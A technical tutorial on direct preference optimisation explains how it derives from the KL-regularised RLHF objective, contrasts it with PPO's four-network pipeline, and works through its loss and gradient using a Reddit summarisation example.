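# Direct preference optimisation (DPO): training without a reward model or critic, and the risk of overfitting a fixed dataset

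## Background: learning from preferences with a reward model and PPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to pursue the same goal as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a separate network to score responses, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of an online course on RLHF, divides the classic version into three parts: collecting preferences, training the scoring network, and reinforcement learning. DPO keeps the first part and replaces the other two with a single loss computed on the pairs,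 so training needs no scoring network or reinforcement learning loop, and the model writes no new text while it trains.

DPO leaves out parts of an older pipeline, which can be explained with one example. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes models that OpenAI trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he has his first ever date tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival, and they are going to cycle to the beach. Two of the models summarised this post. In summary A, he is going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago, and wants to know what to bring and what to do. In summary B, it is his first ever date, they are cycling there, he would like tips, and he is nervous and excited. Both summaries are accurate, but B keeps more of the post. Suppose a reader prefers B.

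Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the OpenAI pipeline on the openly available Pythia models, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a newer algorithm with PPO on the same Reddit data.

### The language model as a policy

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software draws one, appends it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, spell out the match: the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model's distribution over next tokens is the policy. Multiplying the token probabilities together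 gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These products get very small. If every token in a 30-token summary has a probability of one half, the whole summary has a probability of about one in a billion. Practitioners therefore work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here about −20.8. Making a response more likely means raising that sum.

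The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is the negative log-probability of the examples, so training makes each of their tokens more likely given the tokens before it. For the Reddit task, nobody had to write new examples, because many users had already added short summaries to their own posts. After filtering, Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts and held out about 5% for validation.

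Imitation teaches a model a lot, but the team saw two faults in it. The loss doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms, and training raises the probability of every example in the data, including the bad ones. An SFT dataset also doesn't record which of two responses is better.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

To get that information, the team collected several summaries of each post from the current policy, the SFT model, the post's author and various baselines. Paid labellers saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one. Each judgement yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The published dataset holds 64,832 preference pairs.

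People do not agree perfectly on such questions, even with training. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A model of preferences therefore has to give a probability that one response wins, not a verdict. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

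$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two summaries have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Because only the difference between rewards matters, adding ten points to the reward of every summary of the beach post would not change any prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

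Nobody observes the hidden rewards, so developers train a network to estimate them. This reward model is itself a language model with a different ending. Stiennon and colleagues started from the SFT model and added a layer that outputs one number for the whole summary. They then trained it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

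$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.5, the predicted chance that B is preferred is 73%, and the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Training raises B's score relative to A's, and does so most strongly when the order is wrong.

The resulting scores were good but imperfect. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76.4%. Such an error does little harm when people only read the scores, but it matters much more once a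 training algorithm searches for whatever scores highest.

### The KL-regularised objective

For this reason the goal of RLHF is not simply to maximise the reward. Developers keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for the policy that does best on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

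where the penalty is averaged over prompts in the same way as the reward. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. It is averaged over responses sampled from the policy, not over those in the preference dataset.

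The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. For a single sampled summary, the objective is the reward model's score minus β times the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that summary to the reference model's. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) lists 0.05 as the default β in TRL, an open-source training library. At that value, if the policy makes each token of a 30-token summary twice as likely as the reference model does, the log-ratio is 20.8 and the penalty is about one point of reward.

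Without the reward term, the best policy would be the reference model, so training would leave the SFT model unchanged. Maximising reward alone would put all the policy's probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest, however strange the text, and the KL penalty guards against this. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

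To test the effect of weakening the penalty, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different values of β against an earlier version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, although the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. This is over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as the policy moves further from the reference model to increase an imperfect reward. The same thing happened when the team optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

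### What PPO does in one step

The objective defines the best policy but not how to find it. Ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly, because the policy's responses are sequences of discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling responses, scoring them, and making the better ones more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one general-purpose algorithm for doing this, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

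In the language-model version, which *OPPO* (2025) describes step by step, the policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. Determining whether each response was better or worse than usual requires another network.

This network is the critic, also called the value model. It predicts the finished summary's reward from the post and the part of the summary written so far. Subtracting the prediction from the actual reward gives the advantage. Suppose the critic predicts 1.2 for the beach post and the policy writes a summary whose reward is 2.0 after the penalty. The advantage is +0.8, so PPO makes that summary's tokens more likely. A second summary gets a reward of 0.5, so its advantage is −0.7 and its tokens become less likely. Without the subtraction, both summaries would count as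 successes because both rewards are positive, and the policy could learn only from the difference in their size. That works on average, but the gradient estimates are so noisy that training becomes slow and unstable. Because the policy changes during training, PPO trains the critic throughout the run to keep its predictions up to date.

PPO then makes several passes over the same batch. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the samples, and the more it changes, the less the samples can be trusted as a guide. PPO limits the damage by clipping. For each token it takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the current probability to the probability at the time of sampling, and maximises

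$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it and its advantage is positive, there is nothing to gain from raising the probability past 0.36. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 0.24. In the robot tests, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping and no penalty the average was −0.39, though one task that went badly wrong accounts for the negative sign.

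PPO for language models thus limits how far the policy moves in two ways, which are easy to confuse; Xiao and Zhu even use the same symbol for both. Clipping compares the policy with its state just before the current round of updates, so the comparison point moves during training. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training. Only the KL penalty is part of the objective. PPO uses clipping to optimise that objective. DPO starts from the same objective but does not need clipping.

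### Four networks and what they cost

A PPO run therefore uses four networks. *RPEG* (2026) divides each step into six operations: the policy generates output, the reference model, reward model and critic each process it, and then the policy and critic are each updated. The memory figures below follow Srivastava and Aggarwal's accounting for networks of 7 billion parameters.

| Network | Work in each step | Trained or frozen | Memory |
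| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Writes the responses, then takes an update | Trained | about 126 GB |
| Critic | Predicts the reward at each token, then takes an update | Trained | about 126 GB |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | Frozen | about 14 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | about 14 GB |

A frozen network takes up 14 GB because it stores only its weights, at about 2 bytes per parameter. Training a network also requires storing gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which raises this to about 18 bytes per parameter, or 126 GB. PPO's total is 280 GB, compared with 126 GB for SFT and 140 GB for DPO, which keeps only the policy and the reference model. These figures exclude the intermediate results that a network stores while processing text, so real requirements are higher.

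The critic is usually as large as the policy, so training it takes as much memory and compute. In the summarisation work, the policy, critic and reward model were all the same size. The team also gave the critic its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

The critic also takes up much of the training time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, timed PPO on a model of 4 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. A typical step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generating responses, 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating the critic. The critic's predictions took another 38 seconds, so the critic accounted for about a third of the total. The run used neither a reward model nor a reference model, because a program checked the answers and there was no KL penalty. Computing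 demands like these are one reason several newer reinforcement learning methods also drop the critic.

The pipeline was complex, but it worked. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times as large. At 6.7 billion parameters, about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training was due to the reinforcement-learned model writing longer summaries. The reinforcement learning stage for that model took about 320 GPU-days.

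PPO also takes a good deal of tuning. Srivastava and Aggarwal count a dozen or more interacting settings for PPO, compared with five to seven for SFT and two to four more than that for DPO. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) ranks PPO as needing the most computation per iteration of the methods it analyses that generate text during training. Generation is the main bottleneck because the policy must produce its tokens one after another. DPO's training loop consists only of batched passes over the preference pairs, with no generation and no reward or critic passes, so its computing requirements are close to those of SFT.

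## Deriving the DPO loss from the objective PPO optimises

PPO approaches the best policy gradually, but the KL-regularised objective also has an exact solution that fits on one line. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which predates DPO, includes a proof that maximising the objective amounts to minimising the KL divergence from a particular target distribution. This target was hard to use because its formula contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to use the formula to train on preference pairs without computing the sum. Their derivation takes four steps, which Lambert works through line by line.

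To check each step on a small example, suppose the SFT model could write only three summaries of the beach post, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and β is 1.

### Step 1: find the best policy

The objective averages over prompts. If the policy may be any distribution at all, what it does on one prompt places no limit on what it does on another, so it is enough to solve the problem for a single prompt $x$. Writing the KL divergence out as an average over the policy's own responses gives

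$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. The best policy stays the same, because β is a positive constant:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Any number is the logarithm of its own exponential, so $r/\beta = \log \exp(r/\beta)$. Subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside it, and the two terms merge:

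$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence. A KL divergence compares two probability distributions, though, and the denominator is not one, because its values do not add up to 1. In the example they are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.359, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.2 / e ≈ 0.074, which add up to 1.733. Dividing each value by the total fixes the problem. The total is the partition function,

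$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the division produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The old denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Putting that in and splitting the logarithm leaves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x)$$

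$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on π, so the choice of policy cannot change the second term. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

For the three summaries, $\pi^*$ gives probabilities of about 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The unchanged reference model scores 0.30 on the objective, all of it from reward. A policy that always writes $y_1$ has a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 0.69, so it scores 0.31. Under $\pi^*$ the average reward is 0.74 and the penalty is 0.19, so the score is 0.55, the highest any policy can reach.

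The reweighting is stronger when β is smaller. At β = 10 the best policy hardly differs from the reference model, with probabilities of 0.535, 0.290 and 0.175. At β = 0.1 it generates $y_1$ more than 99.99% of the time.

### Why nobody can compute Z(x)

$Z(x)$ is easy to compute when there are only three possible responses. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{141}$ possible responses of 30 tokens alone, and computing $Z(x)$ requires the reward of every possible response.

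Estimating the sum from a sample doesn't help much either. $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses from the reference model, and a few very good, very rare responses can dominate that average. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward makes a response count about 22,000 times as much. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that, at this β and with rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate takes roughly $10^{40}$ samples for a single prompt.

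So the formula for $\pi^*$ describes the best policy but doesn't give developers a practical way to build it. They could still train a reward model and use PPO to approach $\pi^*$ by sampling. DPO instead rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

### Step 2: express the reward through the policy

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula gives

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

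Moving the reward to one side and multiplying by β then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This equation reverses step 1 by recovering the rewards from the best policy, up to the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$. The other term, β times the log-ratio, is the best policy's implicit reward, $\hat r^*(x,y)$. It depends only on the probabilities that two language models give to one response, and both are easy to compute.

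In the example, the log-ratios are log(0.784/0.5) ≈ 0.45 for $y_1$, log(0.173/0.3) ≈ −0.55 for $y_2$ and −1.55 for $y_3$. Each is below the true reward by log $Z(x)$ ≈ 0.55. The difference between the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is 0.45 − (−0.55) = 1, which equals the difference between their rewards.

### Step 3: substitute into Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Substituting the expression for the reward gives

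$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\hat r^*(x,y_1) + \beta \log Z(x) - \hat r^*(x,y_2) - \beta \log Z(x)\Big)$$

The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\hat r^*(x,y_1) - \hat r^*(x,y_2)\Big)$$

For the first two summaries this is σ(1), or 73%, the same probability that the rewards give. The cancellation makes the method practical because it removes the partition function, which is infeasible to compute. It works because both responses answer the same prompt. If they answered different prompts, two different partition functions would remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that the cancellation also holds for rankings of more than two responses, under a generalisation of Bradley-Terry called the Plackett-Luce model.

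Matrenok and colleagues avoid computing the sum without comparing responses. They replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to that prompt that score no higher. When rewards are continuous, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution, and the partition function is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. The method can therefore learn from single scored responses, but it needs something to produce the scores and a batch of scored reference responses for each prompt before training starts. On LeetCode programming problems, it achieved an average pass rate of 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO.

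### Step 4: take the negative log-likelihood

The first three steps state facts about $\pi^*$, which nobody has yet. The last step puts the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The formula then gives $\pi_\theta$'s implied probability that a labeller would prefer one response to the other, and training adjusts θ to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The implicit reward of $\pi_\theta$ is

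$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the loss used to train a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin. Because the responses are fixed text from the dataset, ordinary gradient descent can minimise the loss directly.

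The example shows that minimising the loss leads back to $\pi^*$. Suppose labellers compare the three summaries a very large number of times, and their choices follow the rewards. Then $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in 73% of comparisons, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ in 73%, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$ in 88%. The loss is lowest when the policy's implied probabilities match these frequencies, which requires margins of 1, 1 and 2. For the first pair, $y_1$ must be e × 0.5/0.3 ≈ 4.53 times as likely as $y_2$. For the second, $y_2$ must be e × 0.3/0.2 ≈ 4.08 times as likely as $y_3$. The only three probabilities that have these ratios and add up to 1 are 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. Training doesn't need to compute $Z(x)$ because a language model's probabilities add up to 1 by construction.

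### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

A reward model can output any number for any response. DPO's implicit reward is more restricted because it is computed from a policy whose probabilities must add up to 1. This raises the worry that DPO cannot express some preferences that a reward model could learn.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Rewards of 11, 10 and 9 for the three summaries are equivalent to 1, 0 and −1. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards. They also lead to the same best policy, because adding 10 to every reward multiplies every term of the reweighted reference model by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor. A method therefore only has to find one member of the right equivalence class.

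By Theorem 1 of their paper, if β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every class of equivalent rewards contains such a member, of the form $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some policy π. The proof subtracts $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function in the class. That amount depends only on the prompt, so the result stays in the same class, and by step 2 it equals the implicit reward of the best policy. In the example, this member is 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55.

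They also prove that each class has only one such member. Adding a constant to all three numbers would multiply the policy's three probabilities by the same factor, so they would no longer add up to 1. DPO therefore fixes the arbitrary constant that a reward model leaves open, but doesn't restrict the reward in any other way. The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. The words "for some policy" matter more, because the policy can be any distribution, including one that a given network cannot produce.

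### What DPO takes from PPO

Describing DPO as "derived from PPO" is loose, because the four steps use only the objective the two methods share. The clipped loss, the advantage and the critic are parts of PPO's method for optimising that objective, and other algorithms optimise it without using all three. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists four reinforcement learning methods that estimate advantages without a critic, including GRPO and RLOO. The DPO loss would be the same if RLHF had used one of those methods from the start.

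Matrenok and colleagues call PPO a policy improvement method because it repeatedly makes the current policy somewhat better on its own samples. They call DPO a policy fitting method because it fits the policy to a known formula for the solution.

Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as earlier RLHF methods. DPO and PPO do share an optimum under certain conditions, but they measure different things during training. PPO estimates the reward and KL penalty of responses generated by the current policy, while the DPO loss measures how well the policy's implicit rewards predict the preference labels on a fixed set of response pairs. Until the policy reaches the shared optimum, improving on one measure need not improve the other.

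### When the two methods share an optimum

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give conditions under which DPO and reward-based training both reach $\pi^*$ for the true rewards. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data must be unlimited, and the policy must be able to represent $\pi^*$. Reward-based training also needs a reward model that can represent the true reward.

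DPO and PPO can agree under weaker assumptions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods have the same solutions for any number of pairs, however poorly those pairs cover the possible responses. The proof assumes exact optimisation, a reward model that can express the same reward functions as the policy, and a policy that can represent DPO's best fit to the data. Even then, both methods would learn the same bad policy from a handful of misleading pairs.

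Bradley-Terry assumes more than a consistent order of preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, express the assumption as a test on any three responses. Each preference probability $p$ is converted into log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The log-odds of preferring the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first must add up to zero. Circular preferences fail this test, but so can preferences with a consistent order. For example, labellers might prefer B to A, A to C, and B to C, each 73% of the time. Given the first two figures, Bradley-Terry requires the third to be 88%, so no set of rewards fits all three. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit predicts 66%, 66% and 80%.

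A larger network doesn't fix this, because the restriction comes from giving each response a single score. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry model has the same restriction, so this failure is not a reason to prefer PPO to DPO.

The two methods can need different amounts of data. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model restricted to a few features can reduce it to about $(k \log d)/n$. If five of 1,000 features matter, these errors are $1000/n$ and roughly $35/n$, ignoring constants. Real datasets also cover a limited range of responses, and many have just one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain.

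Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition. In their view, the two methods are equivalent only if $\pi^*$ gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Their argument rests on a consequence of step 2:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

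If the reference model gives the rejected response a sufficiently higher probability than the chosen one, the best policy still gives it a higher probability. This can easily happen when the responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen summary has 60 tokens, the rejected one has 30, and the reference model gives every token a probability of one half. The chosen summary's log-probability is then lower by 20.8. At β = 0.05, a reward one point higher offsets only 20 of this difference, so the best policy gives the better summary less than half the probability of the worse one.

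This is a good reason not to assume that the DPO loss will always make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, but the equivalence still holds. The substitution in step 3 is valid whatever the sign of that log-ratio, and the optimum in question is also the optimum of the RLHF objective, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Both methods inherit the reference model's tendencies because the objective penalises deviation from it.

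### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Step 1 allowed the policy to be any distribution, as if a table stored a separate probability for every response to every prompt. A neural network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries. Changing a parameter to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, so the network cannot represent most distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what the loss does when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$.

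Each policy the network can represent has an implicit reward, and these rewards form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the reward on this surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the dataset. If the true reward, or an equivalent one, is on the surface, DPO finds it regardless of the weights. Otherwise, the weights determine which errors the policy makes.

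The example has three responses with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than the third.

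Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, and the policy can reflect that only by raising θ. With β = 2, training settles near θ = 0.5, where the probabilities are 0.507, 0.186 and 0.307. The best response is now the least likely of the three, and the average reward has fallen to 0.88. Reward-based training with accurate rewards would instead lower θ to about −0.33, because it maximises average reward minus the KL penalty over the policies that θ allows. The probabilities would then be 0.231, 0.447 and 0.322, and the average reward would be 1.13.

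The labels in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model, their number is unlimited, and the reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The outcome still depends on which pairs were collected. If most comparisons were between the first response and the second, DPO would lower θ and the policy would improve.

Shi and colleagues similarly find that when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$, reward-based training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. Collecting fresh pairs during training does not always close the gap. When only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it trains on the preferences directly. Such reward models exist. OpenAI, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

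Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix, AuxDPO. During training it adds a free number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, so the loss can fit the labels without the policy having to account for all of them. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that, to a first approximation, would not change the policy that reward-based training would produce. In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express for small changes in θ, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the free numbers absorb. The policy then moves towards the second response, regardless of which pairs dominate the data.

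The AuxDPO experiments tested the openly available Llama 3.1 8B model on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains fit the theory, but the free parameters that AuxDPO attaches to individual responses might also absorb labelling errors, and the two effects can't be separated using accuracy alone.

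## What a DPO training step computes, and why it needs no critic

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on only four numbers, the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model each assign to the chosen and rejected responses. A training step computes these numbers, combines them into a margin, and updates the policy's parameters to widen that margin.

### From batch to update

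A step starts with a batch of preference pairs; Rafailov and colleagues use 64 by default. The software joins each response to its prompt and runs the text through the policy. Because the response already exists, one parallel pass gives the probability of every token in it, whereas generating a 30-token response would take 30 sequential passes. The software then adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. It leaves out the prompt's tokens, which would cancel anyway because both responses follow the same prompt.

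The reference model processes the same texts in the same way. The rest of the calculation takes four lines, shown here as pseudocode:

```
policy_gap    = logp(policy, chosen) - logp(policy, rejected)
reference_gap = logp(reference, chosen) - logp(reference, rejected)
margin        = beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)
loss          = -log(sigmoid(margin))
```

The formula in the previous section compares the policy with the reference model before it compares the two responses. The code subtracts in a different order but gets the same margin. It then averages the loss over the batch, computes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and updates them slightly, leaving the reference model unchanged.

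Take the beach post again, with summary B chosen and summary A rejected, and set β to 0.1. Partway through training, the numbers might look like this:

| | Chosen (B) | Rejected (A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference log-probability | −40 | −38 |
| Policy log-probability | −39 | −41 |
| Log-ratio | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. The policy's implied probability that a labeller prefers B is therefore σ(0.4) ≈ 0.599, and the loss is −log 0.599 ≈ 0.513. When training began, the policy was a copy of the reference model, so every pair had a margin of 0 and a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

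The margin can be positive even when the chosen response is less probable than the rejected one. The reference model gave A about 7.4 times the probability of B. If the policy had only narrowed that gap, with log-probabilities of −39.5 for B and −38.5 for A, the margin would be 0.1 even though A was still 2.7 times as probable. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model, examined training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. In almost half of them, the policy gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one.

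### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

This follows from the chain rule. The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the margin depends on θ only through the policy's two log-probabilities, each multiplied by β. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so their gradients are zero.

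Training moves against the gradient, so the pair pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. It equals the policy's implied probability that the labeller would have made the opposite choice, which is 1 − 0.599 = 0.401 in the example. The weight is largest when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly:

| Margin | Implied probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight |
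| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with a margin of −2 therefore gets more than seven times the weight of one with a margin of 2. The push is one pair's contribution, and many pairs acting together on shared parameters can still lower the probability of a chosen response, as a later section explains.

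The reference model appears in this gradient only through the weight. Its log-probabilities are used to measure how far the policy has already moved on a pair, which determines how much weight the pair still gets. DPO has no separate term like PPO's KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model.

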